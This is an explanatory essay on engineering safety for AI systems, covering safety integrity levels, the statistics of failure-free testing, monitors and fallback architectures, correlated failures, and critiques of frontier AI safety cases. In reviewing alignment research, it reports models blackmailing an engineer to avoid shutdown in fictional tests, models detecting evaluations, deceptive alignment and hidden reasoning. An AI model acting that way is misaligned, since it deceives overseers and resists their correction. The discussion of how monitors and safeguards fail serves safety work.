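Engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to control it. The classifier's developers could collect more photographs of dark skin and retrain it. If they can't get enough, they might write a safety requirement that the classifier must not call a mole benign if the patient's skin tone is outside the tested range, and that the clinic must send such patients to a dermatologist. The software that recognises these photographs and withholds the result is a safety function, a part of the system meant to prevent a hazard or limit its effects.

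A new measure can bring new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which engineers add to an aircraft's electronics bay because of the risk of fire, but which may itself fail. At the clinic, patients with dark skin might now wait weeks longer for a diagnosis. The engineers therefore return to the hazard analysis after each change and repeat the process until it produces no new requirements.

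Engineers also have to decide how dependable each safety function must be. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that this depends on how much the function has to reduce risk. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once every 5,000 years. The cut-off valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed, can be at most 1 in 500.

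The international standard IEC 61508 groups these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The valve needs SIL 2. A function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less falls below SIL 1. *HSE's Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* says engineers commonly call such a function "sub-SIL".

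These ranges apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For a function that acts more often, such as the clinic's check on every photograph, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. HSE says the lowest rate anyone can claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years.

HSE's guidance also assumes that, in a well-designed plant, an operator who needs to act will fail to do so correctly about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred. A human check therefore provides roughly SIL 1 protection at best. These figures are for plant operators rather than doctors, but a developer who relies on a "human in the loop" for more protection than that would need unusually good evidence.

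### Why software needs different evidence

Engineers can show that a valve meets its target by testing many identical valves and counting how many stick. Valves stick because of wear, dirt and small manufacturing flaws, so the failures are roughly random and past rates predict future ones. Fitting a second valve also helps, because both are unlikely to stick at once.

Software failures are systematic, meaning that they result from flaws in the design. If two parts of a program can change the same number at the same time and corrupt it, the program will fail whenever that happens, however new the computer is, until someone changes the design. A second copy of the program would fail in the same way at the same moment. Khlaaf therefore argues that measuring random failures is the wrong way to establish the safety of software, and that FMEA and similar hardware methods are unsuitable for AI.

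The usual alternative is to build software so carefully that few faults get in, with more rigorous methods for higher integrity levels. *ONR's Computer Based Safety Systems (2023)*, which the UK's nuclear regulator wrote for its inspectors, calls this "production excellence". It means following current technical standards, running a proper quality management system, testing every function, and having the system checked by people who didn't specify or design it. As a second line of evidence, the regulator wants a team independent of the suppliers to examine the finished software, how it was made and the tests. If this team finds many faults, inspectors should doubt the production process as well as the software.

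Even then, ONR considers one in 10,000 the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system, which rules out SIL 4. Its guidance also limits the combined claim for several weak computer-based protections against the same accident to a failure probability of about one in ten, because they might all fail together, like the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared.

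Production excellence doesn't transfer easily to machine learning because, Khlaaf argues, developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. The developers of the classifier could write perfect training code, review every line, and still train the classifier mostly on photographs of light skin. No line of code specifies how to handle dark skin, so a reviewer has nothing to correct. She suggests extending production excellence to the data by recording where they came from and what they contain.

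I think Khlaaf goes slightly too far in dismissing measured failure rates. ONR highly recommends statistical testing of software, which makes sense because the inputs vary even if the program doesn't. The clinic can measure the share of cancers the classifier misses, but that share depends on the patients as well as the classifier. If the clinic opened a branch where half the cancers were in patients with dark skin, the share missed would rise from 7% to 15% without any change to the model. A failure rate for an AI system therefore means little unless we know the operational design domain in which it was measured.

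### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings this work together in one argument. According to guidance from ONR that *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* quotes, it should show that the company has assessed the hazards and risks, defined suitable limits and conditions, and put adequate safety measures in place. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Part of the clinic's case might look like this:

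- **Main claim:** the classifier is acceptably safe for sorting photographs of moles at this clinic.
- **Argument:** the hazard record covers every significant hazard, and the clinic has reduced the risk from each one to a tolerable level.
- **Supporting claim:** the classifier does not wrongly reassure patients whose skin tone is outside the tested range.
- **Evidence:** results from tests of the safety function that withholds these patients' results.

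Mylius shows how to build a safety case from STPA. The main claim depends on preventing each loss, which in turn depends on preventing each hazard. The argument continues through the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to evidence about particular safety measures. If a measure fails, the company can trace which claims the failure undermines.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the supporting claims to entail the main claim, just as W and S must entail R in Jackson's formula. This forces the writers to state assumptions they might otherwise leave out, such as that the hazard record is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what someone has measured from what they want to conclude. For example, testers may have measured that the safety function made no mistakes in their tests, but the useful claim is that it will work on the clinic's patients. That claim needs a further argument that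 the test photographs resemble the ones the clinic will take.

Evidence can be accurate and still do little to support a claim. For example, finding that the classifier misses 7% of cancers overall doesn't show that it works equally well on all skin tones. The overall rate would be 7% if the classifier missed 7% in every group, or if it had the unequal rates described above. Since the result is just as likely whether the claim is true or false, it should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. Testing the claim requires separate results for light and dark skin.

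According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the main dangers in writing a safety case are complacency and confirmation bias. They ask people to attach specific doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument. A doctor might object that the clinic's new camera makes skin look lighter, so the safety function could fail to recognise dark skin. The writers must then refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Either way, they record it so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. Another approach is to start with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

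A finished safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident readers can be in that estimate. A company might claim with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours. More testing could increase that confidence without making the system any safer.

### Rating again, and watching until retirement

After adding safety measures, the engineers rate the hazard again. If tests showed that the clinic's measures had reduced the probability of harm to remote, the entry would move from 2B to 2D and the risk from high to medium. Someone with the authority to accept that risk would then have to do so. According to NDIA, the US military has required this acceptance since 2007 before it exposes people or equipment to a hazard.

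The rating depends on assumptions that can stop being true after release. The clinic would need to compare the classifier's results with later diagnoses, separately for each range of skin tones. This is slow because a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. The clinic could detect changes in its patients, cameras and software much sooner, and treat any change outside the operational design domain as a reason to stop and reassess.

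Engineers also have to plan for a system's retirement. When the clinic replaces the classifier, someone has to remove the old version and check that nothing can still start it. Knight Capital did not do this with Power Peg.

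## Should safety evidence rest on the model or on the system around it?

The clinic's safety case could rest on evidence about the classifier, such as how rarely it misses a cancer. It could also rest on evidence about the simpler software around the classifier, which withholds results that are likely to be wrong. Anyone who builds a product on an AI model has to decide how much to rely on each kind of evidence, and that depends first on how much they can learn about the model by testing it.

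### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who has seen n trials and no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest value of p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is very close to −p, so

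n ≈ 3/p

To claim that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4,700 trials in total. If the developer then repairs the fault, the count for the repaired system starts again at zero.

Somebody also has to judge whether each trial succeeded. The table is based on an assumed one minute per judgment and 2,000 working hours per person per year.

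| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free trials | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 person-years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 person-years |

For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of uses. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner at about one in a billion per hour, because all the aircraft of one type may together make up to a billion flights. Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years. Their figure is around 115,000 years, because they ask only for even odds that the system will run as long again without failing. By either standard, testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century.

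Repairing faults as testers find them doesn't shorten the testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs before it failed less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

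Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite 1993 papers by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini for the conclusion that testing alone can't assure safety-critical software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Many uses of AI need only modest claims about reliability. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours once in 1,000 conversations, nobody gets hurt, and 50 hours of checking would support a claim about that error rate. Testing alone is not enough when failures must be very rare, either because each one does severe harm or because people use the system so much. An assistant that handles a million requests a day and fails dangerously once in a million will endanger somebody about once a day.

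### When the trials don't match the use

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby say testers must select trials at random from the real pattern of use and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI.

If 2% of real requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on one in ten of them, then it fails on at least one in 500 requests overall. A million perfect trials in other languages would not reveal this. Hostile users make the problem worse because they search for inputs that make the model fail. Krueger also worries that a capable AI might behave well only because it has worked out what its testers want to see. Even an exact copy of real requests would then be a misleading sample if the AI could tell from something else that it was being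 tested.

Updates weaken the evidence too. Strictly, 3,000 clean trials of last month's model are not evidence about this month's unless the developer can argue that the changes don't matter. A programmer can often show which parts of a conventional program an edit affects, but further training can adjust numbers throughout a neural network. The changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o update each looked beneficial on their own, but together they made the model sycophantic.

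Aircraft makers face the same arithmetic but also know how their software works. On Bloomfield and Rushby's account, n failure-free hours normally give even odds of another n. But if engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the software contains no faults, n clean hours make another 10n likely. The makers might then test for 10,000 hours to cover the first 100,000 hours of flying, and use that experience to justify the next year's flights. (Early passengers bear more risk per flight under this scheme, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the risk is still low enough.)

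The developer of a neural network can't get this prior confidence by reviewing the code, because the code doesn't show what the network has learned. Evidence about how the developer trained the network might provide some of it, if good behaviour in training reliably carried over to new situations.

### How far does alignment training carry over?

Anthropic's researchers put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could get what it wanted by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to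 about 3%.

In another set of examples, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the assistant was never tempted itself. Training on these examples matched the best result from the rewritten ones, a rate of about 1%, with less than a twentieth as much text. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

Training on near copies of the test lowered the model's misbehaviour score on the test but did not improve its results in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developer loses a way to detect misbehaviour while most of the misbehaviour remains. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained more broadly. A low score is therefore weak evidence in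 a safety case unless the developer can show that the training didn't target the test.

Other findings are also mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people already knew how to measure these problems. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer who looks only at the final stage of training could miss the difference.

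Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning as evidence, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

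These percentages aren't failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations meant to prompt misbehaviour. If one came up in every 10,000 jobs, a model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would do so about three times in a million jobs. But nobody knows how often these situations come up, or which others would prompt misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect. Alignment training can carry over, but developers have to run more tests to find out whether it has, so it can't yet do for a neural network what knowledge of the design does for an aircraft.

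### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". A developer who wants safe AI looks for evidence that the model will behave well. One who wants safe use assumes that the model may behave badly and designs the rest of the system to prevent that from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between these approaches and favour the second. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they more bluntly tell developers to "stop trying to align AI models" and to engineer systems that use AI safely.

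The usual way to rest safety evidence on the system is to add a safety function that is independent of the model and simple enough for engineers to understand completely. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a drone flown by AI must stay inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and conventional guidance software takes over if it crosses the limit. The safety case for keeping the drone in its airspace then needs strong evidence about the navigation and guidance, and almost none about the AI. It would need more evidence about the AI if the drone could hit people inside that airspace.

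Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways of adding AI to an existing plant or vehicle, both of which keep the old control software as a backup. A monitor repeatedly selects whether the AI or the old software controls the plant for the next moment. It checks the state of the plant rather than the AI's commands, so the AI can issue unusual commands as long as the plant stays within bounds.

In one architecture, the plant already has a separate safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers have previously shown that this function is adequate, and now have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. The monitor and the old software are there to prevent needless shutdowns, which Winther and Fredriksen regard as a matter of reliability rather than safety.

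That separation is incomplete because the AI affects how often the safety function is needed. The chemical tank's cut-off valve, which could fail once in 500 demands, was good enough because the tank needed it only once every 10 years. If a new AI controller nearly overfilled the tank every month, the same valve would let it overflow about once in 42 years, even though nothing had interfered with the valve. The safety case therefore also needs a limit on how often the AI will trigger the safety function. The monitor helps enforce that limit, so it matters for safety here too.

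In the other architecture, the plant has no separate safety function, and the old control software has been keeping it safe. Engineers then have to support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the plant has left its set bounds, and hands control to the old software before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old software can keep the plant safe from the state in which it receives it.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail.

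Whether the monitor can act in time depends on how fast the plant changes. Suppose a reaction vessel becomes unsafe at 200°C, its temperature can rise by at most 2°C a minute, and the old software takes five minutes to stop a rise. If the monitor checks once a minute, the threshold for handing over can be no higher than 188°C, because the temperature could rise by 2°C before the next check and by another 10°C after the handover. If the temperature could rise by 50°C a minute, no workable threshold would be low enough. In Jackson's terms, the maximum rate of heating belongs in W, and the handover is safe only if that figure is right.

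### What a simple guard can't see

Cars show how hard it can be to keep the safety function simple. Winther and Fredriksen suggest using AI for smooth cruise control while radar and a few fixed rules prevent collisions. To keep the car in its lane, they suggest sensors that follow a cable under the road, but this would work only on roads with such a cable.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident about simple guards for cars. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that handled more kinds of accident would have to recognise what is around the car, which generally requires machine learning.

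If the guard relies on the AI's perception of the road, it will share the AI's mistakes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A separate program that checked the car's plans against the same perception data would have had the same errors.

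Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant has ordinary controls, a second system that brings it back within limits while it keeps running, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. A car could similarly have an AI driver, a second AI with its own sensors that looks only for danger, and a simple emergency brake. The safety case relies mainly on the brake. The second AI makes the brake's sudden stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate, but the case has strong evidence only for hazards the brake can handle.

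### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" for the safety of a system in the place where people use it, and "upstream" for the safety of a general-purpose model before anyone knows what customers will do with it. Upstream evaluators ask, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how easily users can trick it into breaking its rules. Downstream engineers ask what could go wrong in a particular hospital or factory. A humanoid robot in a care home might need a limit on the force it can use on frail residents, while in a factory it might mainly need a switch that disables it before maintenance staff come near.

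Upstream tests may find that tens of percent of attempts to trick a model succeed, while downstream engineers often aim for one failure in a million. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the higher rate is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used. If a model can only choose between three approved replies, a successful trick may achieve nothing.

Khlaaf's argument for assessing each use separately applies even to simple machinery. A member of McDermid's team advised on an electric car motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and found it harder to consider all the possible arrangements than to analyse one actual design.

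Evidence about a model can still help the engineers who build a system around it. A developer may know that the model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. A car maker can turn that into a specific question, such as whether German road signs differ from the French ones the model learned from. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, so that an argument about the model can support an argument about the system that uses it.

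For some hazards, no downstream engineer will add safeguards around the model. A thief who copies a model can run it without safeguards, and someone planning a biological attack won't add them. Safety evidence about these hazards has to cover what the model can do, how it responds to requests for help with an attack, and how well its owner protects it from theft.

### Tasks without a safe state

A guard must be able to recognise danger and have a safe way to respond. A train can stop, but much of the work people give language models has no equivalent safe action. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that when an AI does research or writes letters, it is hard to specify a correct result, let alone check for one. Blocking a doubtful answer may not be safe. Someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack may be worse off if a guard suppresses the reply.

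Some difficult tasks have results that are easy to check. Conventional software might be bad at planning deliveries but able to confirm that no driver in an AI's plan exceeds the legal working hours. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for bias by running the same model on slightly different inputs, which could be the same job application under two names. Each check covers only the hazard its designer had in mind, so a delivery plan that passes the hours check might still send a heavy lorry over a weak bridge.

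An AI agent's actions are often easier to guard than its words. For the company with AI agents on its network, it takes judgement to decide whether an agent's email is misleading, but ordinary access controls can detect and refuse a credential that the company never issued, without any judgement.

Guards also limit what the AI can contribute. Winther and Fredriksen concede that a monitor which checks an AI's output against rules will reject good ideas that the rules don't allow, so it limits how clever the AI can be. Monitoring the state of the controlled system instead avoids this problem, but only if there is time to recover. When an AI recommends a drug dose, that system is the patient, whose state may not change until after they have taken the drug. Even a simple emergency brake can limit an AI driver, which may have to avoid the best manoeuvre in case it wrongly triggers the brake.

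When checking requires judgement, the checker will probably be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and want checkers that differ from the models they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. But showing that an AI checker is reliable requires evidence about a model, which raises the testing and training difficulties described above. Their advice to stop aligning models therefore goes too far. Someone has to make the checker trustworthy, and a checker has to intervene less often when the model it monitors behaves better.

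### Do the layers fail together?

Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful in one job out of 100, and a checker misses one harmful attempt in 100. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's, harm gets through in one job out of 10,000. Independence also saves a great deal of testing. A developer could support each figure with about 300 failure-free trials, whereas testing the two together to one in 10,000 would take 30,000. (Two claims that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with only about 90%.)

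Now suppose that the agent and the checker each still fail in one job out of 100, but a tenth of those failures are shared because the same unusual request confuses both. The shared failures alone let harm through in one job out of 1,000, ten times as often as before. The remaining failures coincide in fewer than one job out of 10,000, so they add little to the total. A third layer with the same weakness wouldn't help much, because the same requests would confuse it too.

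Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the versions for 100 years and most likely never see it. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds.

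At failure rates high enough to measure, the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently has been a poor predictor. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Researchers have argued about the credibility of such experiments, but other experiments got the same result. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same problems because some problems are hard for everyone.

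AI models may have more in common than those programs did. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If a company adapts one general-purpose model to do a job and adapts it separately to check the work, the two versions could share the same weakness.

Dung and Mai looked for this kind of overlap among alignment techniques. Three of the seven they studied are cheap enough to fit easily into current practice. These train a model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

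- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns to deceive its trainers early in its development.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Using all three would therefore add less protection than their number suggests. Dung and Mai found a better combination in two other techniques. One has AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, the only threat these two share is dangerous generalisation. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Dangerous generalisation threatened six of the seven techniques, which makes Lindsey's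 remark about poor generalisation more worrying for a developer who relies on several of them.

Two techniques that share a condition won't necessarily fail in the same job. Dung and Mai also deliberately left out monitoring and other protection outside the model. They think such protection is valuable because it works so differently.

A safeguard can fail from the same cause as the system it protects, even when the two are very different. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were a safeguard against MCAS errors, but the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that they had to deal with while trying to stop it.

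## Do safety cases for frontier AI meet the engineering standard?

Anyone who builds a product on a general-purpose AI model has to rely on the model's developer for some of the evidence about it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should present that evidence in safety cases, as the operators of nuclear plants do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most of this work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the engineering behind it. The paper's criticisms apply well to the early research papers and less well to Anthropic's recent risk reports, though outside reviewers have found serious faults in those reports too.

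### From reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale plant. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulator set goals and left companies to show how they met them, because the companies knew their own technology best and a detailed rulebook would soon go out of date. Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. AI changes faster than any of these industries, so setting goals rather than detailed rules has a clear appeal.

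*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, 2024) describes four ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue inability (the model is too weak to cause one), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (the model could cause one but won't) or deference (AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe). Inability is the easiest to support with today's tests, but once models become capable enough, developers will need one of the other arguments.

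In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, published the same year, Marie Buhl and colleagues considered a wider range of hazards, including help with making weapons, and admitted that nobody yet had a clear idea of what such a case would look like. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and researchers there and elsewhere wrote sketches and templates. These include separate arguments that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, that safeguards would contain an agent its developer doesn't trust, and that training models through debate would make them honest enough. Most of these papers show what an argument might look like, without trying to prove that a particular model is safe.

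Anthropic and Google DeepMind then wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, the policies that govern how they handle dangerous models. Anthropic has since loosened its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the policy's third version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. British law requires offshore operators to produce a safety case, but an AI developer without such an obligation can write a weak one and release its model anyway.

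### What developers had published by late 2026

By early November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk, but no reviews of similar documents from other developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI did join Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, but METR wrote the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself.

Anthropic's series of risk reports began as practice for obligations it expected to have later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its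 bioweapon filters off*.

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has eight main claims. Six of them fit the types that Clymer and colleagues described:

| Anthropic's claim | Type of argument |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
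| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Trustworthiness |
| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
| Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | Completeness of the hazard analysis |
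| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Outside the four types |

Anthropic calls this a risk report, but it has the parts of a safety case. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" in the third claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and tests of their alignment. It describes what each line shows as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how the four lines combine.

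If a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model is misaligned in this way, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three, four independent lines lower the probability to about 0.3%. But if all four would mislead the reader for the same reason, they count as only one line, and the probability falls only to about 8%. At least some of the lines could share such a flaw if the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, saying that models' awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

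### A case written at the end

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases for frontier AI partly by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues note that this justification depends on AI developers adopting those industries' methods as well as the term "safety case". Otherwise, the safety record of nuclear plants is not evidence for the safety cases that AI developers produce.

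The most important difference between safety cases for frontier AI and those in engineering is when developers do the safety work. In much of the frontier AI literature, a developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions, though they say developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. Aircraft and engine makers also test finished products, for example by checking what happens when birds hit them, but they argue that their products are safe largely because of design decisions, and the tests are one step in that argument.

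A safety case started early can change the system. If a developer lists help with biological weapons as a hazard before training, it can filter the training data. A developer that discovers the problem in the week of release will probably add a safeguard and hope it is good enough.

Feakins and colleagues extend this criticism to *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and others at the AI Security Institute. That paper does discuss development, but it proposes a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, and implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think culture matters more as systems become more capable. Knight Capital's 97 ignored warning emails support this view, since no code in the trading program could have made anyone act on them.

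This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's August report, which describes how the company trained its models and how it reviews them before using them internally. The report also discloses mistakes the company made. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

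One disclosure shows why engineers keep checking their assumptions after release. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed filters against requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026, by which time about 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges there. Tests could have accurately shown that the filters recognised nearly every dangerous request, but the assumption that every request passed through a filter would still have been false.

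### Evidence without an argument

Feakins and colleagues also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. In their example, from a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, test results are the only support for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

Suppose a model fails all 300 hacking tasks in a test. To claim from this result that the model poses "no risk", the developer has to argue that the tasks are at least as easy as real attacks, that the testers gave the model the tools an attacker would have, that the model performed as well as it could, and that nobody will soon find a better way to use it. Even then, 300 failures rule out only success rates above about one in 100. Writing out the argument shows these assumptions to readers, who might know that one is false. This example is one claim from one template,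 so it doesn't show how common this kind of overclaiming is.

The other main weakness Feakins and colleagues find is in risk assessment. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal would become a hazard under this definition. Such a goal might do harm a thousand times without reaching the threshold, and sycophancy might never reach it. An ordinary hazard record would include the goal even if its effects were mild.

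One proposal is that developers' own capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, could grow into something like safety integrity levels. The comparison is loose because a capability threshold describes what a model can do and triggers precautions, but doesn't limit how often those precautions may fail. Developers would still have to set that limit.

Some of Feakins and colleagues' other complaints matter less, such as their objection to "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators read a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases, and that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases. But Bloomfield and Rushby, who know the engineering tradition well, also suggest starting from the claim that a system is unsafe and trying to refute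 it.

### Deceptive alignment and weapons

Feakins and colleagues draw their own small case study in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which goals branch into smaller goals until each one is supported by evidence. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear beneath it. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different goals. The other is the model having capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

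For each event, the argument divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from existing research, on subjects that include filtering training data, auditing models, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring for deception. They work through the weapons hazard like this:

1. The model can help because its training data includes relevant information. The data is too extensive for the developer to remove everything dangerous.
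2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so some risk remains.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. The person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what is left, including any extra sycophancy from the training on human feedback.

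The fourth step would improve on much current practice because it treats sycophancy as a drawback of a safety measure and requires a particular person to accept that drawback before release. OpenAI had no such step for the GPT-4o update.

However, the example is a weak safety case by the definition the paper quotes. That definition ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment, but the example's top goal mentions neither. The example also includes no estimates of likelihood and no tolerable level of risk. Human feedback and deliberative alignment both work by training the same model, and Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that such techniques may fail together.

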